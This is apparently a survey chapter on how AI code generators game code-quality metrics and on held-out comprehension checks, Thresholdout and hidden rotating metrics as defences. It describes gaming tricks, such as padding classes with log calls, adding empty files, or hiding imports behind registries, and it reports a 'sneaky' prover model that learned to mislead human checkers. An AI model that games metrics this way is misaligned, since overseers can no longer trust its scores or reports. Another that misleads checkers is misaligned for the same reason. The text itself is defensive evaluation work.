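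The search was still useful to developers. Schröder and colleagues selected 13 suggestions that involved at most ten classes and improved at least two measures, then asked 11 developers to assess them. The developers agreed that the classes in all 13 were in the wrong module, although two disagreed with each other about one case. They considered the proposed destination right or partly right in seven, and four suggestions were ready to implement. They approved none of the new modules the search proposed.

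Moving a class was sometimes the wrong fix, because the class was dead code that the team should delete or belonged to a feature that the company planned to change. Two developers gave nearly the same reasons about future plans but reached opposite conclusions. The metrics were therefore useful for locating problems but much less useful for choosing solutions, which is a reason to use them to start a review rather than to decide when a refactoring is finished.

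### Cohesion metrics that move in opposite directions

Cohesion metrics often conflict, which complicates preventing gaming by requiring several of them to improve together. In *An experimental search-based approach to cohesion metric evaluation* (Ó Cinnéide, Hemati Moghadam and colleagues, 2016), a search program applied 3,451 refactorings to eight open-source Java systems. It kept a change if it improved at least one of five metrics, which were those in the table above except the original LCOM. The researchers compared every pair of metrics after each refactoring. In 45 percent of comparisons, both metrics improved, both worsened or both stayed the same. In 17 percent, only one changed, and in 38 percent, one improved while the other worsened.

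Moving a field from a class to its parent class is a typical source of conflict between cohesion metrics. SCOM falls because the field is no longer in the same class as the methods that use it, while CC often rises. Adding a field that no method uses worsens LCOM5, SCOM and LSCC but doesn't change TCC or CC.

The 38 percent figure would probably be lower for arbitrary changes. Random refactorings usually make every cohesion metric worse, so the metrics would agree, but the search rejected such changes. An optimizer rejects them too, so the figure is a reasonable guide to how much these metrics would disagree if a team used them as targets.

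The conflicts make gaming harder, since a change that raises one score often lowers another. But they also block genuine improvements, and some of the easiest tricks satisfy every metric, as the logger does. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues searched for changes that improved two metrics at once and found more of these overall than changes that improved only one of the two.

### What engineers look for in a design

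Simons, Singer and White (2015), in *Search-based Refactoring*, asked whether the metrics used in this kind of search match software engineers' opinions. Five experienced engineers each designed a cash machine and a cruise booking system, producing ten class diagrams. Members of professional societies then each rated how understandable, reusable and flexible one of the diagrams was. The researchers compared 49 responses with five metrics, including a count of direct couplings between classes.

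None of the 15 correlations was statistically significant, and Simons and colleagues conclude that there is little or no relation between the metrics and engineers' judgment. That is too strong for coupling, because the survey is too small to establish or rule out a link with understandability. Designs with more coupling were rated less understandable, with a correlation of −0.27, and with 49 responses only correlations beyond about ±0.28 count as significant. The estimate is also close to the −0.29 that Muñoz Barón and colleagues found between cognitive complexity and averaged ratings of ease.

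When explaining their ratings of understandability, 22 engineers wanted information that a class diagram doesn't contain, such as how the system behaves or what it is for. Thirteen mentioned unclear or wrong responsibilities, and ten mentioned how clearly the design matched the problem. The engineers mentioned coupling five times when explaining their flexibility ratings and five times when explaining their reusability ratings. Simons and colleagues did not test LCOM, because a class diagram doesn't show which methods use which fields.

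They also cite an attempt to improve Apache Ant, a Java build tool, by optimizing such metrics, but an expert did not consider the resulting design better.

### Dependencies, faults and maintenance work

Some effects of dependencies, such as longer build times, can be measured directly. At Adyen, a full build took almost an hour, so the company rebuilt only modules that had changed and those that depended on them, directly or indirectly. Moving a frequently changed class into a widely used module would force many rebuilds. Schröder and colleagues estimated the total build time by multiplying each module's predicted build time by the number of times it would need rebuilding, given how often it and its dependencies changed. A generator can't lower the actual build time by adding a logger to every class.

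Large classes tend to have more dependencies and more faults, which makes the link between dependency metrics and faults less clear. LCOM and the coupling count belong to the family of class metrics that El Emam and colleagues found to be mostly proxies for size. Coupling may still matter if it adds to the number of methods a developer has to understand. That number best explained maintenance time in the inheritance experiment by Prechelt and colleagues.

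Developers also don't seem to choose refactoring work by these metrics. Simons and colleagues describe a study by Bavota's group of the history of three Java projects, in which developers mostly refactored code that the quality metrics had not flagged. This could mean that the metrics miss what matters to developers, or that developers mainly refactor the code they happen to be working on.

### How coupled AI-written code is

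Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, report that more capable models generate more bloated and coupled code. In the first of their two experiments, five models and human programmers solved 90 contest problems in Python, and an analyzer counted code smells. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder with 480 billion parameters, wrote 11 overlong methods, and a 30-billion-parameter version wrote 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 5, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote 2 and Llama 3.3 wrote none. The human solutions contained one.

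This is evidence that some stronger models write longer methods, but the counts are small. Zhu and colleagues note that weaker models often gave up or failed before writing enough code to trigger the warning. A more structured prompt did not reduce the number of long methods and may have encouraged them, because it told the models to put the core logic in a single method called `solution`.

The results on coupling come from the second experiment, which used only the largest Qwen model. The model ran inside MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer, and built 20 applications, including games, a finance tracker and a bookstore. Because the experiment didn't compare models, it can't show that coupling increases with capability.

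A generator can satisfy a request for structure superficially. After early trials produced programs with one huge class, Zhu and colleagues told the agents to use object-oriented design and separate files. The agents did create separate files, but they scattered related behaviour among them and made many modules depend on unstable ones. The researchers call this a "modular mirage".

Their strongest statistical result is a correlation of 0.94 between lines of code and the number of architectural smells, which they present as a law linking volume to declining quality. But a larger program would normally contain more smells even at the same quality, so smells per thousand lines would be a better test.

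Slater (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Technical Debt and Pattern Violation*, found the opposite pattern, with the weaker, open model producing the badly coupled code. Slater compared OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with open models on whether their code followed a prescribed architecture, in which the core logic must not import details such as database code. Llama 3 broke the rules 80 percent of the time, sometimes creating circular dependencies between layers. Slater calls the problem "hallucinated coupling", meaning that a class works correctly but imports something it shouldn't.

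*Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (Zhang, Wen and Tempero, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison with human designs. Zhang and colleagues used a postgraduate assignment to program the board game Kalah. They compared 93 student projects from 2021 and 57 from 2024 with projects by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, keeping only programs that passed all 19 tests.

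The models' projects generally had fewer classes and less total coupling than the students'. But they often had higher coupling per class and lower cohesion, and their largest class tended to contain more of the program. The models also left out parts of the game. In 2021, 78 percent of student projects had a class for houses, compared with 19, 12 and 0 percent of the models' projects, even though the prompt asked for classes that matched the concepts in the requirements.

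Zhang and colleagues also varied the design advice in the prompt. Each column of the table gives medians for about 90 programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The version of LCOM used here ranges from 0 to 1.

| | No design advice | "Clear object-oriented design" | Detailed design advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Lines of code | 108 | 132 | 159 |
| Total coupling | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Average LCOM | 0 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
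| Largest class's share of the lines | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| Code smells per 1,000 lines | 425 | 320 | 207 |

Without advice, the model typically put the whole game in one class, which gave the best scores for total coupling and LCOM. Both scores got worse as the design became more modular. Rewarding low coupling and low LCOM would therefore have trained the model to ignore the design advice. GPT-5.4's total coupling also rose when the prompt asked for a clear design, but its LCOM improved.

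More classes are not automatically better for a game of about 150 lines, and a simple list of numbers can represent the houses well. Nobody tested which version was easiest to change, for example by adding a rule or a third player.

Evidence from larger projects is mixed. For *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026) built ten applications with the AI code editor Cursor, averaging 16,965 lines and 114 files. The applications were 91 percent functionally correct on average, but analyzers found thousands of design issues, including duplicated code and classes with several responsibilities. After checking SonarQube's findings by hand, the researchers removed 1,612 as false positives, which shows how much unchecked issue counts can mislead. The study had no human-written versions for comparison. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World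 Repositories* compares AI-generated code with human-written code and finds only small differences on code-level metrics, including graph-based measures of complexity. People choose which AI code to keep in real repositories and often edit it, which may explain part of the contrast with code straight from a model.

### What gaming costs the generator

A generator optimized for a metric will usually make the easiest change that improves the score, so the important question is whether faking an improvement is easier than making a real one.

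Faking cohesion takes far less work than improving it. Adding two log messages to `ShippingDesk` brings its LCOM to 0, and the change touches one file with almost no risk of failing a test. Splitting the class means finding every place in the project that uses it and deciding which of the two new classes each needs. LCOM is therefore about as easy to game as a comment bonus. The module-level cohesion metric at Adyen was only slightly harder to game, since each gain required moving a class.

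Coupling between modules is harder to game in an existing codebase. To merge modules, a generator has to move a lot of code and update the imports, and a limit on file length or a reviewer would catch the result. Replacing imports with an event bus requires changing both ends of every call between modules, and tests may then fail because a message arrives late or has no handler. In a new program, however, the generator can write everything in one class from the start, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did without being asked to reduce coupling.

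When a team calculates propagation cost as a share, the generator can improve it by adding empty files, without changing existing code. A tool could ignore modules that no other module uses, but the generator could then add a pointless import of each one. A second target, the number of direct links, would catch these imports and also the event bus, which increases the links from three to four. It would not catch a registry or a function call built from text, because an analyzer that reads only imports doesn't detect such links.

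Current tools struggle to make real improvements in coupling. *SmellBench* (2026) inserted design flaws into real repositories and asked two coding agents, running six language models between them, to repair them. The agents had particular trouble with complex changes across several files. In *Needle in the Repo*, edits that had to control dependencies nearly always failed. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (2025) found that models could confirm a clear case of tight coupling or low cohesion but did worse when they had to find the related classes or methods themselves. When a real repair is this difficult, even a trick that takes moderate effort can be the easier way to raise the score.

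A dependency rule can be more robust than a score. If a team forbids `tariffs` from importing `checkout`, the check either passes or fails, and the generator can't improve the result by adding loggers or empty files. The generator can still get around the rule with a bus or a registry, but that gives a reviewer one specific thing to look for. Someone who understands the design has to write the rules, and the generator must not be able to edit them.

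## Held-out comprehension checks and rotating metrics

Dependency metrics, like complexity scores, are computed from the code itself, so a generator that receives the score can search for edits that improve it. A held-out check measures what readers can do with the code, and the generator receives neither the measurement nor any feedback based on it. Such checks are rare in research on generated code. Of the 628 studies that Kadam reviewed, only 70 measured any quality besides the one their technique targeted. Kadam's own comparison at equal budgets included measures that the techniques had not optimized.

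### A protocol for one check

Suppose a team wants to know whether an analyzer loop has made its generated code clearer, and it has kept each function as it was before and after the loop. The check could run as follows:

1. When the generator has finished, draw functions at random from everything it wrote. If the team always checks the same module, whoever tunes the generator can concentrate on that module.
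2. Recruit readers who did not write the code, prompt the generator or review its output.
3. Give each reader the old version of some functions and the new version of others, in random order, but never both versions of the same function.
4. For each function, ask the reader to predict an output, find a planted fault or make a change.
5. Record whether the answer is right and how long it took.
6. Report only the totals, such as 80 percent correct before the loop and 78 percent after. Keep the functions, the questions and the individual answers secret.

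For `shipping_fee`, an output question could ask what a member pays to send a 25-kilogram express parcel to France. The answer is 70, which is the heavy rate of 60 plus the express surcharge of 20 minus the member discount of 10. For a fault question, the team could change `fee > 30` to `fee >= 30`, give readers a description of the tariff and ask which line is wrong. For a change task, the team could ask the reader to remove the express surcharge for members, then run tests on the reader's code.

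An advantage of planted faults is that the same kinds fit almost any program. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* used five kinds: numbers shifted by one, altered conditions, altered arithmetic, one named constant swapped for another, and changed control flow, such as an `else if` turned into an `if`. The study also kept the fault-finding task secret until participants had finished writing their code, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

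Random order matters because readers speed up with practice. In an experiment described below, students needed about 16 seconds less for each successive piece of code, and their accuracy did not fall. If everyone read the old versions first, the new ones would look clearer than they are.

Questions must also require understanding of the code. Feitelson describes a multiple-choice test of whether people remembered a variable name. The right answer, `full_pathname`, was listed with implausible alternatives such as `full_mathname`, so a participant could pick it without having read the code. Similarly, if participants are asked only what a function does, they may find the answer in its name or comments. A readability check should keep names and comments, since they are part of what it tests, and include questions about edge cases that can't be inferred from a name.

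Asking readers whether they understood the code is not enough. In an experiment by Scalabrino's group on 50 Java methods, participants said they understood the method in 69.5 percent of cases but answered at least half of the questions about it correctly in only 50.2 percent.

### Which task and which measure

Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, compared 14 measures of code comprehension. Five experienced engineers ranked eight Java methods by difficulty over three rounds, reading one another's anonymous reasons between rounds. Then 44 students worked on the same methods. The researchers used Kendall's τ to check how well each measure taken from the students reproduced the engineers' ranking. τ is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way and −1 if they order every pair oppositely.

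| Measure taken from students | Agreement with the engineers (τ) |
|---|---|
| Time to predict an output | 0.86 |
| Time to predict an output, correct answers only | 0.79 |
| Time to write a summary of the method | 0.71 |
| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Reading time before the questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
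| Correctness on a question about syntax | −0.37 |

Eight methods make 28 pairs, so a τ of 0.86 means that ordering the methods by time matches the engineers' order for 26 pairs and reverses it for 2. One syntax question was whether a certain constant appeared in a condition. A reader can answer that by scanning for the constant, so a check should not include such questions.

The experiment is small, and its eight methods solve eight different problems. A check for metric gaming compares two versions of the same function, which will usually differ less in difficulty than these methods do, so even the best measure may separate them less clearly. The engineers' ranking also reflects how hard the code seemed to them, not how well anyone could change it. The result is still a good reason to record time as well as accuracy, and to use output questions as the standard task, with fewer fault and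 change tasks.

### What a check costs

The number of answers depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. If readers answer correctly with probability p₁ on one version and p₂ on the other, the usual formula for the number of answers per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the check an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 80 against 70 percent correct, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 answers per version. The table uses four minutes per answer, roughly the time people took to find faults in unfamiliar code in the planted-fault experiment.

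| Correct answers on the two versions | Answers per version | Reading time for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 11 hours |
| 80% and 70% | 290 | 39 hours |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 | 145 hours |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 | 867 hours |

At $60 an hour, detecting a ten-point difference costs about $2,300. That is affordable when choosing a generator or analyzer loop, but not for every commit. Most teams can't afford to detect a two-point difference.

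The formula also requires independent answers, but answers about the same function tend to be similar. If the team collects m answers per function and they correlate at ρ, it needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many answers. With ten answers per function and a correlation of 0.1, the team needs about 550 answers instead of 290. Asking one question about each of 290 functions is therefore better than asking ten about each of 29.

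Detecting a difference in time often takes fewer answers than detecting one in accuracy. Suppose an answer one standard deviation above the average on a logarithmic scale takes 1.8 times as long as a typical one. Then 170 answers per version are enough to detect a 20 percent difference in time. A team should still look at both measures, because readers can trade accuracy for speed, or the reverse.

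The team can also reduce the burden by spreading the check out. Twelve answers per version each week add up to 290 in about six months, and each answer takes a developer only a few minutes. The team has to wait for the full total before drawing conclusions, because if it checks the result every week and stops as soon as the difference seems large, it will often stop on a difference caused by chance.

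### Later changes as a test of clarity

A reader who can change code correctly has probably understood it, so researchers can test the code's clarity without a quiz by having someone modify it later. Some have done this with agents instead of people.

In SlopCodeBench, a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, agents repeatedly extend their own programs across 36 problems divided into 196 steps. Each step specifies only the program's external behavior, so the agent decides how to organize the code. The agent starts each step with its existing code but no memory of the earlier conversation. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, and later steps add other languages, so an agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout has a lot to rewrite.

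The agents could not see the tests or the quality scores. Structural erosion, the share of complexity in functions that are already complex, rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs and in 53 percent of the histories of 473 human-written projects. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' code as per commit in the human projects. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, since a step adds a whole feature and a commit may fix one line.

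Prompts about quality helped at the start. One listed patterns of wordy and overengineered code to avoid, and it lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.64 to 0.42 for GPT-5.3 Codex. After that, the code usually deteriorated about as fast as without the prompt. Only GPT-5.4 ended with better scores than it started with. The two quality prompts tested also raised the cost per step by 12 percent on average, and the share of steps that passed every test fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. An instruction can therefore make a single sample of code look better without making the project easier to maintain, and a check of only first drafts would miss this.

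The benchmark doesn't show that eroded code caused later failures. The agents' success on the core tests fell from 65 percent on the first step to 36 percent on the last, but the later steps may be harder, and nobody gave the same late step to an agent starting from clean code. The erosion measure is based on cyclomatic complexity, so it misses whatever that metric misses. The models tested are also older than the current ones.

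Wang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *MaintainCoder*, came closer to isolating the effect of the code. They took problems from five existing benchmarks and changed the requirements in four ways: adding functions, altering the interface, replacing the data structures or requiring error handling. Several pipelines solved the original problems, and GPT-4o-mini then had to adapt each solution to the changed requirements, so the maintainer's skill was the same for every solution.

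Two of the pipelines, AgentCoder and MapCoder, use several agents or steps to get the first answer right. MaintainCoder, which the researchers built, uses agents to choose design patterns and review the structure before writing code. The table shows the results when all of them used GPT-4o-mini. "Solved" is the percentage of changed problems for which at least one of five attempts passed the tests.

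| Pipeline | APPS: index | APPS: solved | CodeContests: index | CodeContests: solved | xCodeEval: index | xCodeEval: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 63.3 | 35.5 | 57.8 | 24.2 | 56.1 | 23.4 |
| AgentCoder | 63.3 | 21.0 | 62.5 | 18.2 | 60.9 | 18.0 |
| MapCoder | 67.8 | 30.5 | 66.1 | 25.0 | 63.6 | 15.6 |
| MaintainCoder | 69.5 | 50.5 | 65.8 | 32.6 | 60.5 | 27.3 |

On xCodeEval, MapCoder's code had the highest Maintainability Index and was the hardest to adapt. On all three benchmarks, AgentCoder's code scored at least as high on the index as code from the model alone, but did worse after the change. If the team had used this index to choose a pipeline, it would have chosen wrongly on two of the three benchmarks.

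The researchers conclude that static metrics fail to reflect maintainability, but their other results are more favorable to the metrics. When the pipelines used DeepSeek-V3 instead, AgentCoder and MapCoder had both a lower index and a lower success rate than the model alone on every benchmark. Cyclomatic complexity matched success rates even better. With both models and on all three benchmarks, MaintainCoder had the lowest complexity and the highest success rate. No pipeline was optimizing either score, so these results show how well the metrics rank ordinary code, not how well they work once code is optimized for them.

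Success after a change also depends on whether the code worked before it. MaintainCoder solved 57 percent of the original xCodeEval problems, and the model alone solved 46 percent. That difference could fully explain MaintainCoder's lead after the changes, 27 to 23 percent. A team running such a test should include only functions that passed their tests before the change.

The paper also reports the percentage of lines that the maintainer changed, which a generator could easily lower by adding unnecessary code. The figure was 29 percent for MaintainCoder's APPS solutions and 140 percent for those of the model alone, even though the maintainer changed slightly more lines in MaintainCoder's code (19 compared with 17). The percentages differ so much because MaintainCoder writes longer programs.

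Teams can borrow the design with two adjustments. They can draw the changes from their own planned work, since a generator tested on the same four kinds of change every time can adapt to them, for example by adding error handling everywhere. They can also have people make some of the changes, because a model may be able to change code that a colleague could not follow.

### Language models as readers

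Using models instead of people would cut the cost of collecting 290 answers to almost nothing. A model can predict outputs, look for planted faults and make changes for every version of every function. But it is hard to know whether code that is difficult for a person is also difficult for the model.

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026), in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, gave nine language models the questions that Scalabrino's group had asked people about Java methods, then compared which methods the models and the people understood. The researchers describe the agreement as partial. The best model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.7 percent, but a rule that called every method understandable would have scored 72.6 percent. A stricter measure, the chance that a model's score ranks a method people understood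 above one they didn't, was between 47 and 59 percent, and guessing gives 50.

The models matched professional developers better than they matched students, and telling a model to answer as a student did not help. All nine are well behind current models, but a stronger model may be a worse stand-in for a person. If it answers every question about a 20-line function correctly, we cannot use its answers to tell a clear version from an obscure one.

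Another option is to train a model on human behaviour. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 trained on data from 160 psychology experiments, none of them about code. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used it to predict each participant's answers in nine published comprehension studies. Centaur typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 20 percent, compared with 16 percent for Llama 3.1. It predicted answers better than Llama in seven studies. The other two were about code patterns known to confuse people, which a check for gamed code needs to handle.

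Model readers may also miss the same readability problems as the generator. A current model can probably work out the `weekday` function or the arithmetic version of `shipping_fee` easily, whereas a person has to trace the character codes or the multiplications. If the generator and the reader come from the same company, they may have learned the same habits from similar training data. A check with such a reader would pass code that is easy for both models but obscure to people.

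One way to reduce this risk is to choose a reader weaker than the generator. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024) applies this approach to grade-school maths problems. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it. Over several rounds of this training, people's accuracy rose when they checked the helpful model's solutions but fell when they checked the sneaky model's.

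The first result suggests that people also find text easier to check when a weak model can check it. The second is a warning for anyone who rewards a generator for satisfying a model reader, because the training also produced wrong solutions that were better at misleading people. Kirchner and Chen tested maths, and the results may differ for code.

Later work has found that training for legibility can reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions got 60 percent of the maths problems right, compared with 80 percent for a model trained only to be correct. The paper proposes having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that is easy to check. The equivalent for code would be a second model that rewrites working code for readers, with tests to confirm that the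 code's behaviour stays the same.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning of 12 models helped weaker models. The more accurate models' reasoning tended to help less. Reward models did not favour the more helpful reasoning, and their scores correlated at only −0.08 with helpfulness after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Both of these later papers leave tests with people to future work, and the second notes that what is legible to a weak model may differ from what is legible to a person.

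For now, model readers are most useful for screening. A team could have a model answer questions about every function and have people read a random sample of them. If the model and the people agree on which version of the code is clearer, the team can rely on the model between human checks, repeating the comparison whenever it changes the generator or the model reader. The team also has to keep the model reader's results out of the generator's feedback and training, or the generator could learn to game them too.

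### What each reported result gives away

A comprehension check can stop being held out if a team uses its scores to choose generator settings, even if the generator never sees the questions. Suppose a team tries 20 settings and collects 100 reader answers for each, and the true rate for every setting is 75 percent correct. The measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 8 points above the true rate on average. The team will adopt a setting that seems to score about 83 percent but would score about 75 percent on fresh answers.

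If the same questions stay in use, the error can last. A setting that happens to suit those questions wins, the team starts its next experiments from there, and later settings fit the questions more closely still. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and a follow-up by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), study this problem for data analysis in general, where each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones. The follow-up presents an algorithm called Thresholdout, which works like this:

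1. The analyst has a training set to use freely and a holdout set that only the algorithm can access.
2. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm calculates it on both sets.
3. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget.
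5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The guarantee uses differential privacy, which limits how much any single item in the holdout can affect the results. With a budget of B, a noise rate of σ and n items in the holdout, swapping one item can change the probability of any series of reports by a factor of at most e^(2B / (σn)). For a budget of 5 and a noise rate of 0.1, this factor is 2.7 with 100 items and 1.1 with 1,000. A larger holdout therefore allows more reports for the same leakage.

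This works well for model readers, because they can answer the same hidden questions about thousands of versions. But a person who has worked out `shipping_fee` once can't read it again without that knowledge, so a human check needs new readers or new functions each time. The reports still reveal which settings did well, however, and the same kinds of question will favour the same kinds of code.

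Reporting only whether the new version is clearer reveals at most one bit of information, while a whole-number percentage can reveal nearly seven. A list of the functions that readers got wrong would show which code the generator should edit. A check with 290 answers takes a while anyway, so a team loses little by reporting one verdict every few months.

Thresholdout protects only against overfitting to the particular items in the holdout. If dense arithmetic is easy for model readers, it will be easy for them in the hidden functions too, and the hidden score will be wrong in the same way as the visible one.

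### Drawing metrics from a hidden pool

Rotation applies the same secrecy to automatic metrics. The team keeps a pool of metrics hidden from the generator, draws one or a few for each round, and replaces them in the next. Adding comments to raise the Maintainability Index doesn't improve a generator's score in a round that counts linter warnings.

Rotating metrics mainly weakens adversarial gaming, since tricks aimed at one tool, such as suppression comments for a particular linter, help only when the team draws that tool. Rotation works best if the generator never receives the scores. If the scores serve as a training reward over many rounds, the generator learns to optimize their average. Drawing one of four metrics at random gives the same average reward as a fixed composite that weights all four equally, so the generator's long-run incentives are the same and the reward is only noisier.

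Rotating metrics still rewards edits that improve several of them. The arithmetic version of `shipping_fee` scores better than the original on cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and line count, so a pool of these three would favour it every time. A pool needs metrics that miss different problems, but no static metric checks whether a name is accurate.

A larger pool also helps less if its metrics share errors, as complexity scores do because they correlate with code length. The table shows how well a pool's average correlates with readability if each metric has a correlation of 0.25 with readability.

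| Metrics in the pool | No common error | Half of the error variance in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.34 |

If metrics share half of their error variance, averaging sixteen of them is no more accurate than averaging two with independent errors. A fifth complexity score therefore adds almost nothing to a pool of four, but a small human check could help a great deal.

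Rotating metrics also makes scores from different rounds incomparable, so the team has to score a fixed set of old code with every metric to see whether anything has improved. Developers who fail a gate deserve to know why, but explaining the reason reveals the metric.

No published experiment seems to have tried rotating readability metrics on a code generator. The closest case, *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, used fixed metrics. It describes an agent that cleaned up C code recovered from compiled programs and was at first scored only on how closely the cleaned code, once compiled, matched the original program. The score rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 within a few rounds, but the code became harder to read because the agent kept machine-made names such as `local_8` and changed as little as possible. The researchers responded with a fixed composite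 of three readability scores. They assumed that models would learn the formula, so they had to make the scores hard to game instead of hiding them.

A direct test would optimize three copies of a generator for the same number of rounds: one against a single metric, one against a fixed composite of the pool, and one against metrics drawn from the pool in secret. Readers who know nothing about the three methods would then answer 290 questions about each copy's code. At four minutes per answer, the 870 answers would take 58 hours.
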